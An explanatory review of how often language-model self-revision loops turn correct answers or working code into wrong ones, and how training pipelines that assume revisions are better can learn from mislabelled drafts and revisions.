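# How often AI revisions make outputs worse, and what happens when training assumes they never do

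## How a revision loop works and how training uses its output

In a revision loop, a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment) answers a request, a model criticises the answer, and a model rewrites it in response. Developers use these loops in deployed products, where the rewritten answer replaces the first before the user sees anything, and in training, where the rewritten answers become data from which the same model or another one learns. A bad rewrite lasts longer in training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) finds from a survey of 1,250 papers that a refinement made during use is lost when the episode ends, while training stores its effects in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

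The draft is the answer before rewriting, and the revision is what a model writes when given the draft and asked to improve it. The critic is the model or step that lists faults in the draft, and the reviser is the one that rewrites it. Often a single model drafts, critiques and revises under different instructions.

In an invented example, the prompt asks for the original price of a coat that costs 80 euros after a 20 per cent discount. The model adds 20 per cent to 80 and drafts an answer of 96 euros. The critic receives the prompt and the draft, and writes that the discount applied to the original price, and 20 per cent off 96 leaves 76.80, not 80. The reviser receives the prompt, the draft and the critique, and writes 100 euros. The critic finds no errors in the new answer, so the stopping rule ends the loop, which returns 100 euros.

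The same loop can also start from a draft that already gives the correct answer, 100 euros. A critic instructed to find faults may object that 20 per cent of 80 is 16, so the coat must have cost 96. The reviser makes the change, the next critique contains no objection, and the loop returns 96. Both runs followed the procedure exactly, and both leave the same kind of record, consisting of a prompt, a draft, a critique and a revision.

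The historical template is Self-Refine, a method from 2023. Chen and colleagues credit it, together with a related method named Reflexion, with establishing the cycle of generating, criticising and revising. It needs no extra training, only one model and a separate instruction for each step. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for version number $t$, its basic form runs as follows:

1. The model writes a draft $y_0$ in response to $x$.
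2. The model writes a critique of $y_t$.
3. If the critique finds nothing left to fix, or the number of rounds has reached a limit, the loop returns $y_t$.
4. Otherwise the model writes $y_{t+1}$ from $x$, $y_t$ and the critique, and goes back to step 2.

*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps this structure but replaces the critique with an abstract restatement of the task. Both loops return the latest version, which may not be the best one. The stopping rule depends on the newest critique and the round count, and no step checks whether $y_{t+1}$ is better than $y_t$.

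Wan and colleagues put Self-Refine's average gain at 20 per cent across tasks, with only modest gains in mathematical reasoning. The larger figure calls for some caution because *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists Self-Refine among the studies that used weak prompts to produce their drafts. A needlessly bad draft leaves plenty to improve, so the gain is poor evidence of how revision affects a model's best first attempt.

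### Revision with and without new information

The coat example is a case of what Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls intrinsic self-correction. The second pass receives the question, the previous answer and an instruction, but no retrieved document, tool output or hint of the right answer.

Other loops use outside information. For code, the system can run the program or its tests and pass the results to the reviser, which is called execution feedback. A search engine can supply documents, a proof assistant can reject an invalid step, and a person can say what is wrong. Developers can also fine-tune a critic, in which case the new information comes in earlier, through the critic's training.

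The argument for intrinsic revision rests on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which mainly covers work up to May 2024, identified this step, writing the feedback, as the bottleneck. For general tasks, it found no reliable evidence that prompted models could correct their answers using their own feedback, except on tasks with unusually favourable properties, such as answers that break into parts. Revision worked well where reliable external feedback existed, and large-scale fine-tuning also made it work.

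Kamoi and colleagues set aside experiments that used the true answers to guide revision, because a deployed system doesn't have those answers. In training, however, a developer often has the answers to mathematics problems and could check every revision against them. Essays and advice usually have no answer key.

By July 2026, almost every new system in Chen and colleagues' corpus grounded its critique in some external signal. They summarized the lesson as "no external signal, no reliable improvement". Revision without an external signal can still improve outputs, but not reliably. Zhang recorded large gains from this intrinsic revision in some combinations of model and task, and losses in others. A developer who sees only the loop's output can't tell which kind of combination produced it.

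### How models learn from examples and from preferences

After its first and largest round of training, a model continues text plausibly but answers questions erratically. Developers then train it further, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model prompts with answers and raises the probability of producing each answer, fragment by fragment. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the procedure normally leaves the prompt out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, so the model learns from the answers alone. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce whatever answer it is given, without comparing that answer's quality to any other's.

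Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. In the recipe that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes as its starting point, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The way the answers were produced favours neither, so all the information in the label comes from the person's comparison. Many newer datasets replace the person with a judge, a model that receives both answers and either picks the better one or scores each, so the label still comes from a comparison.

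The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single score for a prompt and an answer. Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's, assuming that the chance of someone preferring one answer to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. The main model is then trained by reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

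Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can rewrite the scores in terms of the main model's own probabilities, which leaves a single loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

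Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset of pairs $D$. The model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ after prompt $x$. The reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

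The shift $s(y)$ measures how far training has moved an answer's log-probability from its starting point. Before training, the two models are identical, so both shifts are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69 for every pair. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47. The loss depends on the gap between the two shifts. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further.

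The formula's only information about quality is which answer carries the subscript $c$. If the label is wrong, the two answers trade places, and training reduces the loss just as readily by favoring the worse one. Rafailov and colleagues also show that each update carries a weight, which grows when the model's implied scores rank the pair against its label. This concentrates training on the model's mistakes when the labels are correct, but on pairs the model had ranked correctly when the labels are wrong.

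Lambert reports that developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because they are simple to run, although reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better.

### Where revised text enters training

The simplest way to use a revision in training is to have a model imitate it. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a critic lists required changes under a written principle, a reviser applies them, and the researchers fine-tune a Mistral model on the original prompts and the revised answers. This follows the pattern of constitutional revision. Lambert describes that process as the model rewriting its answer under one principle after another, with only the prompt and the last version going into the training set. The reviser's instructions in *Beyond Preferences* also forbid direct reference to the initial answer. This makes sense because the eventual reader will never see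 an initial answer, but it also means that the training example contains no trace of the draft.

Training can also use a revision as the chosen response in a preference pair and its draft as the rejected one. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, describes many approaches of this kind as contrasting "the initial weak response with the refined strong response". Describing the responses this way presumes that the later one is better. An assumed label marks the revision as better only because it came later, without a comparison of the two. In the second run of the coat example, the assumed label makes 96 euros the chosen answer and 100 euros the rejected one.

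Finally, drafts and revisions can be used to train a model to revise. If each training example pairs a draft as input with a revision as output, a bad revision teaches the model to make a good draft worse. *ThinkTwice* (2026) describes a method that avoids this. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the system picks one at random as the draft, and the model then writes several revisions of it. Each revision gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Because the draft is picked at random, some drafts will already be correct, and a revision that makes a correct answer wrong gets no reward.

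*ThinkTwice* is one of several methods that do check revisions. The overview of self-improvement names two others, SELF and STaSC, that keep a revision only if it passes certain quality tests. To the extent that the test is sound, it protects imitation reasonably well. It protects preference pairs less well, because a revision can pass without being better than the draft. If both say 100 euros, the revision passes and the draft still goes into the dataset as the worse answer. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) scores both versions and keeps a revision, after at most five rounds, only when it scores higher than the original. This comparison matters because the revision prompt tells the model that the solution "contains errors or is incomplete" without supplying a correct answer to check that against.

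Without such a comparison, a pipeline relies on the assumption that the later version is better. Zhang distinguishes three policies for a deployed system: keep every draft, accept every revision, or use a gate that decides case by case whether to revise. A pipeline built on assumed labels applies the second policy to its training data, often without anyone having compared it with the other two.

The assumption has some basis. Revision uses extra computation and has a stated purpose, and when most drafts are poor, most changes may well be improvements. Developers have also had some success labeling answers by origin in other settings. Lambert describes two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose preference data took the chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. But that difference in size is a strong reason to expect one side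 to be better before anyone reads the answers. A draft and a revision usually come from the same model, and in intrinsic revision the model gets no new information before its second attempt. An average gain across a dataset also doesn't identify which pairs are labeled the wrong way round.

These errors are hard to detect during training. In supervised fine-tuning, the draft is gone before training starts, so the revision can't be compared with it. In preference training, both versions are present, but the revision is labeled as better without anyone having compared them. For a small DPO run, Lambert recommends watching the loss, the accuracy and the margin between chosen and rejected answers, but all of these measure agreement with the labels. If a model learns from a wrong label to prefer 96 euros to 100, the loss still falls and the margin still widens, just as they would if the label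 were right. Developers can roll back a bad update to a model's weights, as Chen and colleagues point out, but only if someone notices that the update was bad.

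## How often revision turns right answers into wrong ones

When a question has a known answer, researchers can grade both the draft and the revision and count how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, instead of assuming the revision is better. Most of the evidence on bad revisions therefore comes from mathematics, science and reading comprehension, where answers are easy to grade.

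### Counting the changes

A harmful flip turns a correct draft into an incorrect revision, and a recovery turns an incorrect draft into a correct one. If the draft and revision are both correct or both incorrect, the score doesn't change.

The harm rate is the share of correct drafts that revision makes wrong, and the recovery rate is the share of incorrect drafts that it corrects. Because the two rates apply to different groups of drafts, revision with a harm rate of 5 per cent and a recovery rate of 35 per cent can still spoil more answers than it corrects.

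Zhang gives the exact relation. Let $A_0$ be accuracy before revision, $H$ the harm rate and $R$ the recovery rate. Among $N$ questions, $A_0N$ drafts are correct, and revision spoils $A_0NH$ of them. The other $(1-A_0)N$ drafts are incorrect, and revision repairs $(1-A_0)NR$ of those. Subtracting the losses from the repairs and dividing by $N$ gives the change in accuracy:

$$\Delta = (1-A_0)\,R - A_0\,H$$

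Suppose a strong model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and revision has a recovery rate of 40 per cent and a harm rate of 2 per cent. Revision would correct 20 of the 50 wrong answers and spoil 19 of the 950 right ones, for a net gain of one. A weaker model with 600 right answers and the same two rates would gain 160 and lose 12. If the harm rate rose to 3 per cent, the strong model would finish below its starting score, while the weaker one would still have a net gain of 142.

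Setting $\Delta$ to zero and solving for $A_0$ gives a break-even accuracy:

$$A^* = \frac{R}{R+H}$$

With the rates in the example, $A^*$ is about 95.2 per cent. Revision raises a model's accuracy if it starts below that level and lowers it if it starts above. If both rates stayed fixed over repeated revisions, accuracy after each round would be $A_{t+1} = (1-H)A_t + R(1-A_t)$. As long as $R+H$ is below 1, the distance between $A_t$ and $A^*$ would be multiplied by $1-R-H$ every round, so every model's accuracy would move towards $A^*$, even if it began higher. In practice the rates change from round to round, sometimes sharply.

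### The early evidence

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9 to 74.7. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one round of revision lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 per cent to 38.1.

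Some of these samples were small. GPT-4 answered only 200 of the GSM8K questions, so its first drop amounts to eight answers. But all four models the researchers tried ended with lower scores on both tests than they started with, and none of three differently worded review prompts raised the score of GPT-4-Turbo or Llama-2. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. Of the answers it changed, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

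Earlier papers had reported large gains on the same tests. Huang and colleagues traced these to a stopping rule that used the answer key to end the loop as soon as the model was right. Under that rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent on GSM8K and GPT-3.5's to 89.7 per cent on CommonSenseQA. The rule sets $H$ to zero, so only recoveries remain in the equation. On a multiple-choice test, a model could gain this way by switching options at random, since the loop ends once it picks the right one.

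They also tested the effect of weak first prompts on a constrained writing task where the Self-Refine researchers had reported that revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When the first prompt spelled out the requirements properly, the draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Training a model to revise doesn't necessarily stop it from making correct answers wrong. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) describes a model trained on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. The training data included no cases where the previous answer was already correct. When this happened in use, the model turned about 38 per cent of the correct answers into incorrect ones.

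Average accuracy still rose along the chain of revisions, which is possible when accuracy starts low because there are few correct answers to spoil. But with a harm rate of 38 per cent, a chain could settle above 50 per cent accuracy only if the recovery rate also exceeded 38 per cent. To address this, the researchers chose an answer from the whole chain, by majority vote or with a verifier (a model that scores answers), instead of returning the last one.

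### Twenty-nine open models

The broadest count comes from Zhang, who ran 29 models with downloadable weights on three tasks. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K of arithmetic problems, and Corr2Cause of questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of stated correlations. Not every model ran on every task. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, with 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Some of these losses are trivial, such as Qwen2-57B's fall on BoolQ from 89.25 to 89.22 per cent, which is one question out of 3,270.

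Zhang gives the full transition counts for six combinations. A number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model and task | Stayed correct | Harmful flips | Recoveries | Stayed incorrect | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 2,767 | 40 | 96 | 367 | 1.4% | 20.7% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 |
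| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 1,005 | 44 | 130 | 140 | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 1,446 | 50 | 301 | 449 | 3.3% | 40.1% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 1,392 | 49 | 213 | 592 | 3.4% | 26.5% | +7.3 |

The two Llama models have the same recovery rate, but Llama-3.1-8B changed 19.1 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones, more than three times the share for Llama-3.1-70B. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points of accuracy, because it started at 17.4 per cent and had only 230 correct drafts to lose. The larger model lost accuracy because it started at 89.3 per cent, above the roughly 86.5 per cent at which its corrections and new errors would cancel out. A developer who looked only at the change in accuracy would choose the smaller model as the better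 reviser, although it is much more likely to ruin a correct draft.

Zhang estimates by resampling that the larger model lost between 0.1 and 2.1 points. That range doesn't include variation between runs or prompts, and the prompt's wording does affect the balance between wrong answers corrected and right answers made wrong.

#### Doubts about the counts

A grading program has to find the answer in the model's text before marking it, and how it does this can determine the score. In some GSM8K runs, the model had to output either KEEP or CHANGE, and the program kept the draft answer unless the model supplied a valid correction. Under this rule, Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.1 per cent after revision. When the program instead read the answer directly from the revised text, the score was zero.

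The rule can also hide what the reviser does. OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, with no flips in either direction. But the rule kept the draft in 1,301 of 1,319 cases, 432 of them by default, so the absence of flips is little evidence that the model is steady.

Truncated reasoning also makes revision results harder to interpret. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had results close to those of the strong model in the worked example. It began with 1,220 correct answers out of 1,319, then corrected 27 of its 99 mistakes but changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones, for a net loss of four. But 650 of the drafts and 546 of the revisions reached a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) before the model had finished reasoning, and it had to answer anyway. The counts may not hold for a model that can finish reasoning.

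The starting scores on GSM8K are suspiciously low. Llama-3.1-70B scores 35.5 per cent before revision, whereas Huang and colleagues measured 62.0 for Llama-2-70B, an older model of the same size. At least one of Zhang's GSM8K runs allowed only 256 tokens per answer, so many drafts marked incorrect may have been unfinished or badly formatted. If so, part of Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5-point gain came from a second chance to finish or format the answer.

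Gains on Corr2Cause may not reflect better reasoning. Three different models score exactly 84.77 per cent on the drafts, which is very hard to explain unless each model gave a single answer to nearly every question. If always answering "no" scores 84.77 per cent, a model can improve just by answering "no" more often. Qwen3-Coder-30B made the largest gain among the 82, from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, and its final score is suspiciously close to 84.77.

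Some large drops in accuracy are also unexplained. Devstral-2, with 123 billion parameters, falls from 91.4 to 30.5 per cent on BoolQ, well below what random guessing would score on yes-or-no questions. A failure to extract the model's answers correctly seems at least as likely as the model actually changing that many of them. The overall finding that revision often hurts and often helps doesn't depend on these cases, but a precise average harm rate across the 82 combinations would.

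### Harder questions and stronger models

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) moved away from short answers in *RefineBench*. Its 1,000 problems include law-exam essays and humanities questions as well as mathematics, and each has a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, ten on average. GPT-4.1 marks each response, which passes only if it meets every criterion. In the self-guided setting, each of 34 models wrote a first response and could then revise it or stop at each turn, up to five turns in total.

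Twenty of the 34 models finished with a lower pass rate than they started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer, rose from 29.5 to 31.3 per cent, and GPT-5 rose from 27.5 to 29.1 per cent. Nine of the eleven commercial reasoning models improved, by at most 2.6 percentage points.

These changes are small, but low initial pass rates should have favoured revision because most drafts were wrong to begin with. More than three-quarters of GPT-4.1's first drafts failed, yet its pass rate still fell from 23.4 to 21.8 per cent. Its harm rate between the first and last turns must therefore have been more than three times its recovery rate. Models that revised for more turns also tended to have lower final pass rates.

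Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the highest unaided scores in this test, and better models have appeared since. How well those newer models revise their own answers would have to be tested separately. For a model with 95 per cent initial accuracy, the recovery rate must be more than 19 times the harm rate for revision to raise accuracy. A model can therefore get better at revising and still gain less from it, because it makes fewer mistakes the first time.

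In *MatSciBench*, a test of college-level materials science, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions, look for problems in their answers and revise them. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, don't write out long reasoning before they answer. Revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better, lowering accuracy by 2.1 points. The published accuracies imply that revision spoiled roughly 10 per cent of right answers (the harm rate) and corrected roughly 14 per cent of wrong ones (the recovery rate). At those rates, revision breaks even at a starting accuracy below 60 per cent, and the models started at about 67.

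In 69.6 per cent of the revisions that turned a right answer wrong, the model had diagnosed a fault that wasn't there and then tried to fix it. Changes to rounding or precision accounted for another 8.7 per cent, and new calculation errors for 6.9 per cent. Among the drafts that began wrong and stayed wrong, the model repeated its original answer 56.1 per cent of the time. The false diagnoses and the repeated answers are roughly what one would expect if the model's critiques carried only a little information about where the errors were.

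Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. The equation predicts this ordering even if the reviser is no more likely to spoil a correct draft on an easy question, because easy questions produce more correct drafts. This is a problem for training data because pipelines that revise everything apply much of their revision to prompts the model already handles well, where there is the least reason to assume that the later answer is better.

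### What happens over several rounds

Comparing only the first and last turns can hide large changes in between. The preprint of *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also tracked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from turn to turn, an analysis that the main text of the published version omits. At the first revision, 2.6 per cent of all judgements went from correct to incorrect and 1.4 per cent went the other way. At the second, the figures were 19.1 and 8.1 per cent. The share of correct judgements that became incorrect therefore rose from about 6 to 43 per cent, while the share of incorrect judgements that became correct rose from about 3 to 14 per cent. Judgements changed less in later turns, and most stayed the same.

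These shares appear to count checklist items, since far more than 8 per cent of the items were correct at the start, while only 8.1 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's responses passed outright. The pass rate barely changed over the same three turns, rising from 8.1 to 8.5 and then 8.6 per cent. Most of the damage probably fell on responses that already missed at least one item, since losing another doesn't change an all-or-nothing grade. In open-ended work, a revision can therefore lose several good features of a draft and still receive the same grade. DeepSeek-R1 also used 69.7 per cent fewer reasoning tokens after its first turn, and mostly checked that its earlier answer was consistent without looking for another approach.

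The format of an answer affects how often revision changes it. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on free-form and multiple-choice versions of the same questions, with up to five rounds of revision. Free-form answers improved quickly in the first round or two. After that, right answers turned wrong more often, and accuracy levelled off or fell. Multiple-choice answers rarely changed, whether they were right or wrong.

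That seems inconsistent with GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA, which is also multiple-choice. The prompts and models differ, and Huang and colleagues suspected that plausible wrong options made GPT-3.5 more likely to switch answers when the prompt asked it to reconsider. A fixed list of options alone doesn't protect correct answers. The advantage of stopping early looks more robust, although even the first revision did slightly more harm than good in the DeepSeek-R1 figures.

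*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, August 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its system writes eight independent solutions to a mathematics problem, puts each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and chooses the final answer by majority vote. The paper measures recovery (the majority answer changing from wrong to right) and regression (the reverse) as shares of all questions, not of the initially wrong or right ones, so the change in accuracy at each round is recovery minus regression. Across the four rounds, recoveries continued and regressions stayed limited.

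Individual solutions fared worse. Single corrections were noisy, and for some models and rounds their net effect was negative. In one geometry problem with a correct answer of 28 degrees, one solution was right after the second and third rounds but changed to 112 degrees in the fourth, with a critique that missed the mistake. Five of the other seven solutions ended at 28 degrees, so the vote was still correct.

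The weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 29.4 per cent on the MATH500 test when it voted over eight unrevised solutions, and 58.0 per cent with refinement. But refinement takes 104 model calls per problem, compared with eight for plain voting, and Bilal and colleagues did not test plain voting with as much computation. This is a concern because Huang and colleagues had found that, with nine answers each, voting over independent answers beat a debate among copies of the same model, by 88.2 per cent to 83.0. It is also unclear how much the critic contributes. The refined system still reached 55.6 per cent without any critique, so nearly all of the improvement came from rewriting and voting.

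This approach is hard to apply to training data because it depends on a vote. A pipeline that stores each draft with its own revision keeps the noisy individual changes, including those a majority would have outvoted.

### Where revision helps

Revision most obviously helps when initial accuracy is low, though some low scores reflect cut-off answers rather than faulty reasoning. The subject also matters. On RefineBench's law questions, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points from unaided revision and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but both gained little in mathematics and statistics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 revised effectively on a set of competition mathematics problems but gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench as a whole. It is therefore risky to assume that a harm rate measured on one task applies to another, even for the same model.

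Models can also catch mistakes while they are still writing. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' step-by-step reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open models, including ones without special training for long reasoning, often corrected the errors within the same response. This is consistent with the poor results for second passes. If a model already fixes the errors it recognises as it writes, those left in the finished draft will tend to be ones it can't recognise, which makes them harder for the same model to fix on a second pass.

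Models improved most when they were told what a good answer required. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the checklist, without saying which items its draft had failed, its pass rate rose from 29.5 to 75.8 per cent, so at least 65 per cent of its failing drafts must have recovered. Llama-3.1-70B's rate rose from 4.7 to 48.2 per cent with the same change. In the fully guided setting, where the model learned exactly which items it had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4 per cent by the fifth turn. Small models benefited less, and Llama-3.1-8B reached only 30.1 per cent.

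These scores somewhat overstate the benefit of revision, since the checklist is also the marking scheme. Still, they show that Gemini could make most of the needed repairs once it knew the criteria, but could hardly find them unaided. When the researchers revealed only half of the checklist, models fixed the items they had seen and continued to struggle with the rest. Specific, accurate criticism can therefore make the later version much better, but models' willingness to act on criticism also leads them to make the output worse when the criticism is false.

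## How often revision breaks working code

Running the same tests on a program before and after its revision can measure the damage false criticism does to code. A program counts as correct if it passes every test, and programmers call it a regression when a revision breaks a correct program. Tests can also improve the revision by providing execution feedback.

### Revision with and without test results

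*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compares the two kinds of revision on identical drafts. Seven models wrote programs for three Python benchmarks, then revised each program once with Self-Refine, which doesn't run the program, and once with Self-Debug, which gives the model feedback from running it.

Self-Refine lowered correctness in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 8.07 percentage points, and raised it in four. Self-Debug raised correctness in 16, by up to 9.57 points, and made no difference in the other five. Self-Debug rarely broke a correct program, whereas Self-Refine often broke more programs than it fixed. The likely reason is that Self-Debug gives the model test results, which show nothing to fix when the program passes, while Self-Refine asks for criticism, which can lead the model to find faults that aren't there.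 Feedback helped only when the model acted on the failure and produced a rewrite that worked.

The workshop paper *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) found that on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, critics reported flaws in working programs, and the reviser added bugs while trying to fix those flaws. Using a smaller model as the critic, which should have saved money, made the problem worse and raised the total cost because the critique-and-revision loop ran for more rounds.

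A stronger critic doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed their own and each other's programs on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench tasks. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, could not run anything, and had to return either the original program or an improved one. The harm and recovery rates below are calculated from the published counts.

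| Writer | Reviewer | Passing drafts | Repaired | Broken | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Pass rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 6.0% | 78.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 7.2% | 63.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 2.8% | 30.0% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 12.3% | 30.0% | 82.8% |

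GPT-5.5 broke 6 of its own 83 working programs (7.2 per cent), but its pass rate still rose by 12.9 points because it had 33 failing drafts to repair. Claude left only ten failing drafts. At the same 7.2 per cent rate, GPT-5.5 would have broken about eight of Claude's 106 working programs and repaired three, so the quality of Claude's drafts is enough to explain a loss. GPT-5.5 actually broke 13, which made the loss larger, but the difference between the two rates could easily be chance. When Claude reviewed its own code, the pass rate didn't change and the cost per task rose from about 23 to 39 cents.

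Running code can be slow or impractical. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), Maimon, Yoran and colleagues tested whether a model could predict the results instead. They trained CWM, an open code model, to predict what its own program would print for each example test in the problem. The model then compared its predictions with the expected outputs and either submitted the program or rewrote it, up to nine times.

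On 282 competition problems, revision fixed 10.4 per cent of all programs and broke 5.0 per cent, as judged by private tests the model never saw. It broke about 8.7 per cent of the programs that were initially correct (the harm rate) and fixed about 24.6 per cent of those that were initially wrong (the recovery rate). The pass rate rose from 57.8 to 63.2 per cent, and to 65.3 per cent when revision used real test results instead of predicted ones.

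The training was essential. When Maimon and colleagues ran the same loop on two models without it, both lost accuracy. The original CWM fell by 4.8 points on the competition problems, and Qwen3-32B fell by 10.6 points on those problems and 20.1 on a second set. Both models predicted outputs poorly and ignored the feedback. A loop that imitates execution feedback can therefore do as much damage as plain self-criticism if the feedback is unreliable.

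### Rejecting and editing correct programs

These counts combine two steps, deciding that a program is wrong and rewriting it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) measured them separately. Six models from six vendors, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, judged without running any code whether short Python and Java programs met a written requirement. The main set held 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fixed program.

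The reviewers rejected 10.6 per cent of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, 14.0 per cent when they also explained it, and 16.0 per cent when they had to supply a fix as well. Moving from the shortest prompt to the fullest changed 158 verdicts on correct programs from acceptance to rejection and 22 from rejection to acceptance. The reviewers caught only slightly more of the buggy programs with the fullest prompt, accepting 0.8 per cent of them instead of 1.0 per cent.

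Models differed widely in how often they rejected correct programs. Under the fullest prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2 per cent and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4 per cent. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8 per cent and the smaller Claude Haiku rejected 18.6 per cent.

Farrag then ran the fixes that reviewers had proposed. Of the 406 usable fixes for programs labelled correct, 335 left the program still passing its tests. Another 50 failed and 21 didn't run, mostly because the edit had changed a method's name or return type. Together, these made up 17.5 per cent of the edits. When reviewers had correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1 per cent of 3,643 reviews produced a fix that passed, or 85.1 per cent on the two strictest test suites.

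#### What the label audit changed

These error rates depend on knowing which programs are correct, and the labels were unreliable. Farrag took the programs from an earlier study by Jin and Chen, which reported much higher rates of false rejection. Many came from the MBPP benchmark, whose released tests defined their checks but never called them. Any function that loaded therefore passed, including 252 that the benchmark labelled buggy. Once Farrag called the checks, none of the buggy functions passed, and 26 of the 533 entries labelled correct failed.

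The 533 MBPP entries covered only 91 distinct tasks, so reviewers could lose marks repeatedly for rejecting the same faulty program. Eight reference solutions that failed stronger tests accounted for 46 of those entries. In another benchmark, HumanEval, 17 of the 164 reference solutions failed stronger tests.

Farrag removed duplicates, programs whose labels disagreed with the tests, and programs that the tests could not assess. The 10.6 and 16.0 per cent figures come from this audited set. But a test can contain the same mistake as the program, so Farrag then searched for valid inputs that would break the remaining programs labelled correct, concentrating on those that reviewers had rejected. The search exposed defects in 79 of them. One task asked for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input and gave 4 as the answer for 5, although 4! is 24, which is not divisible by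 5. A systematic check of rejected programs confirmed 39 of the new defects, and in 29 of those cases a reviewer had already identified the fault.

| Reviewers and labels | False rejections, verdict only | False rejections, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, released labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, released labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
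| Farrag's six models, labels corrected after the search | 3.7% | 5.9% |

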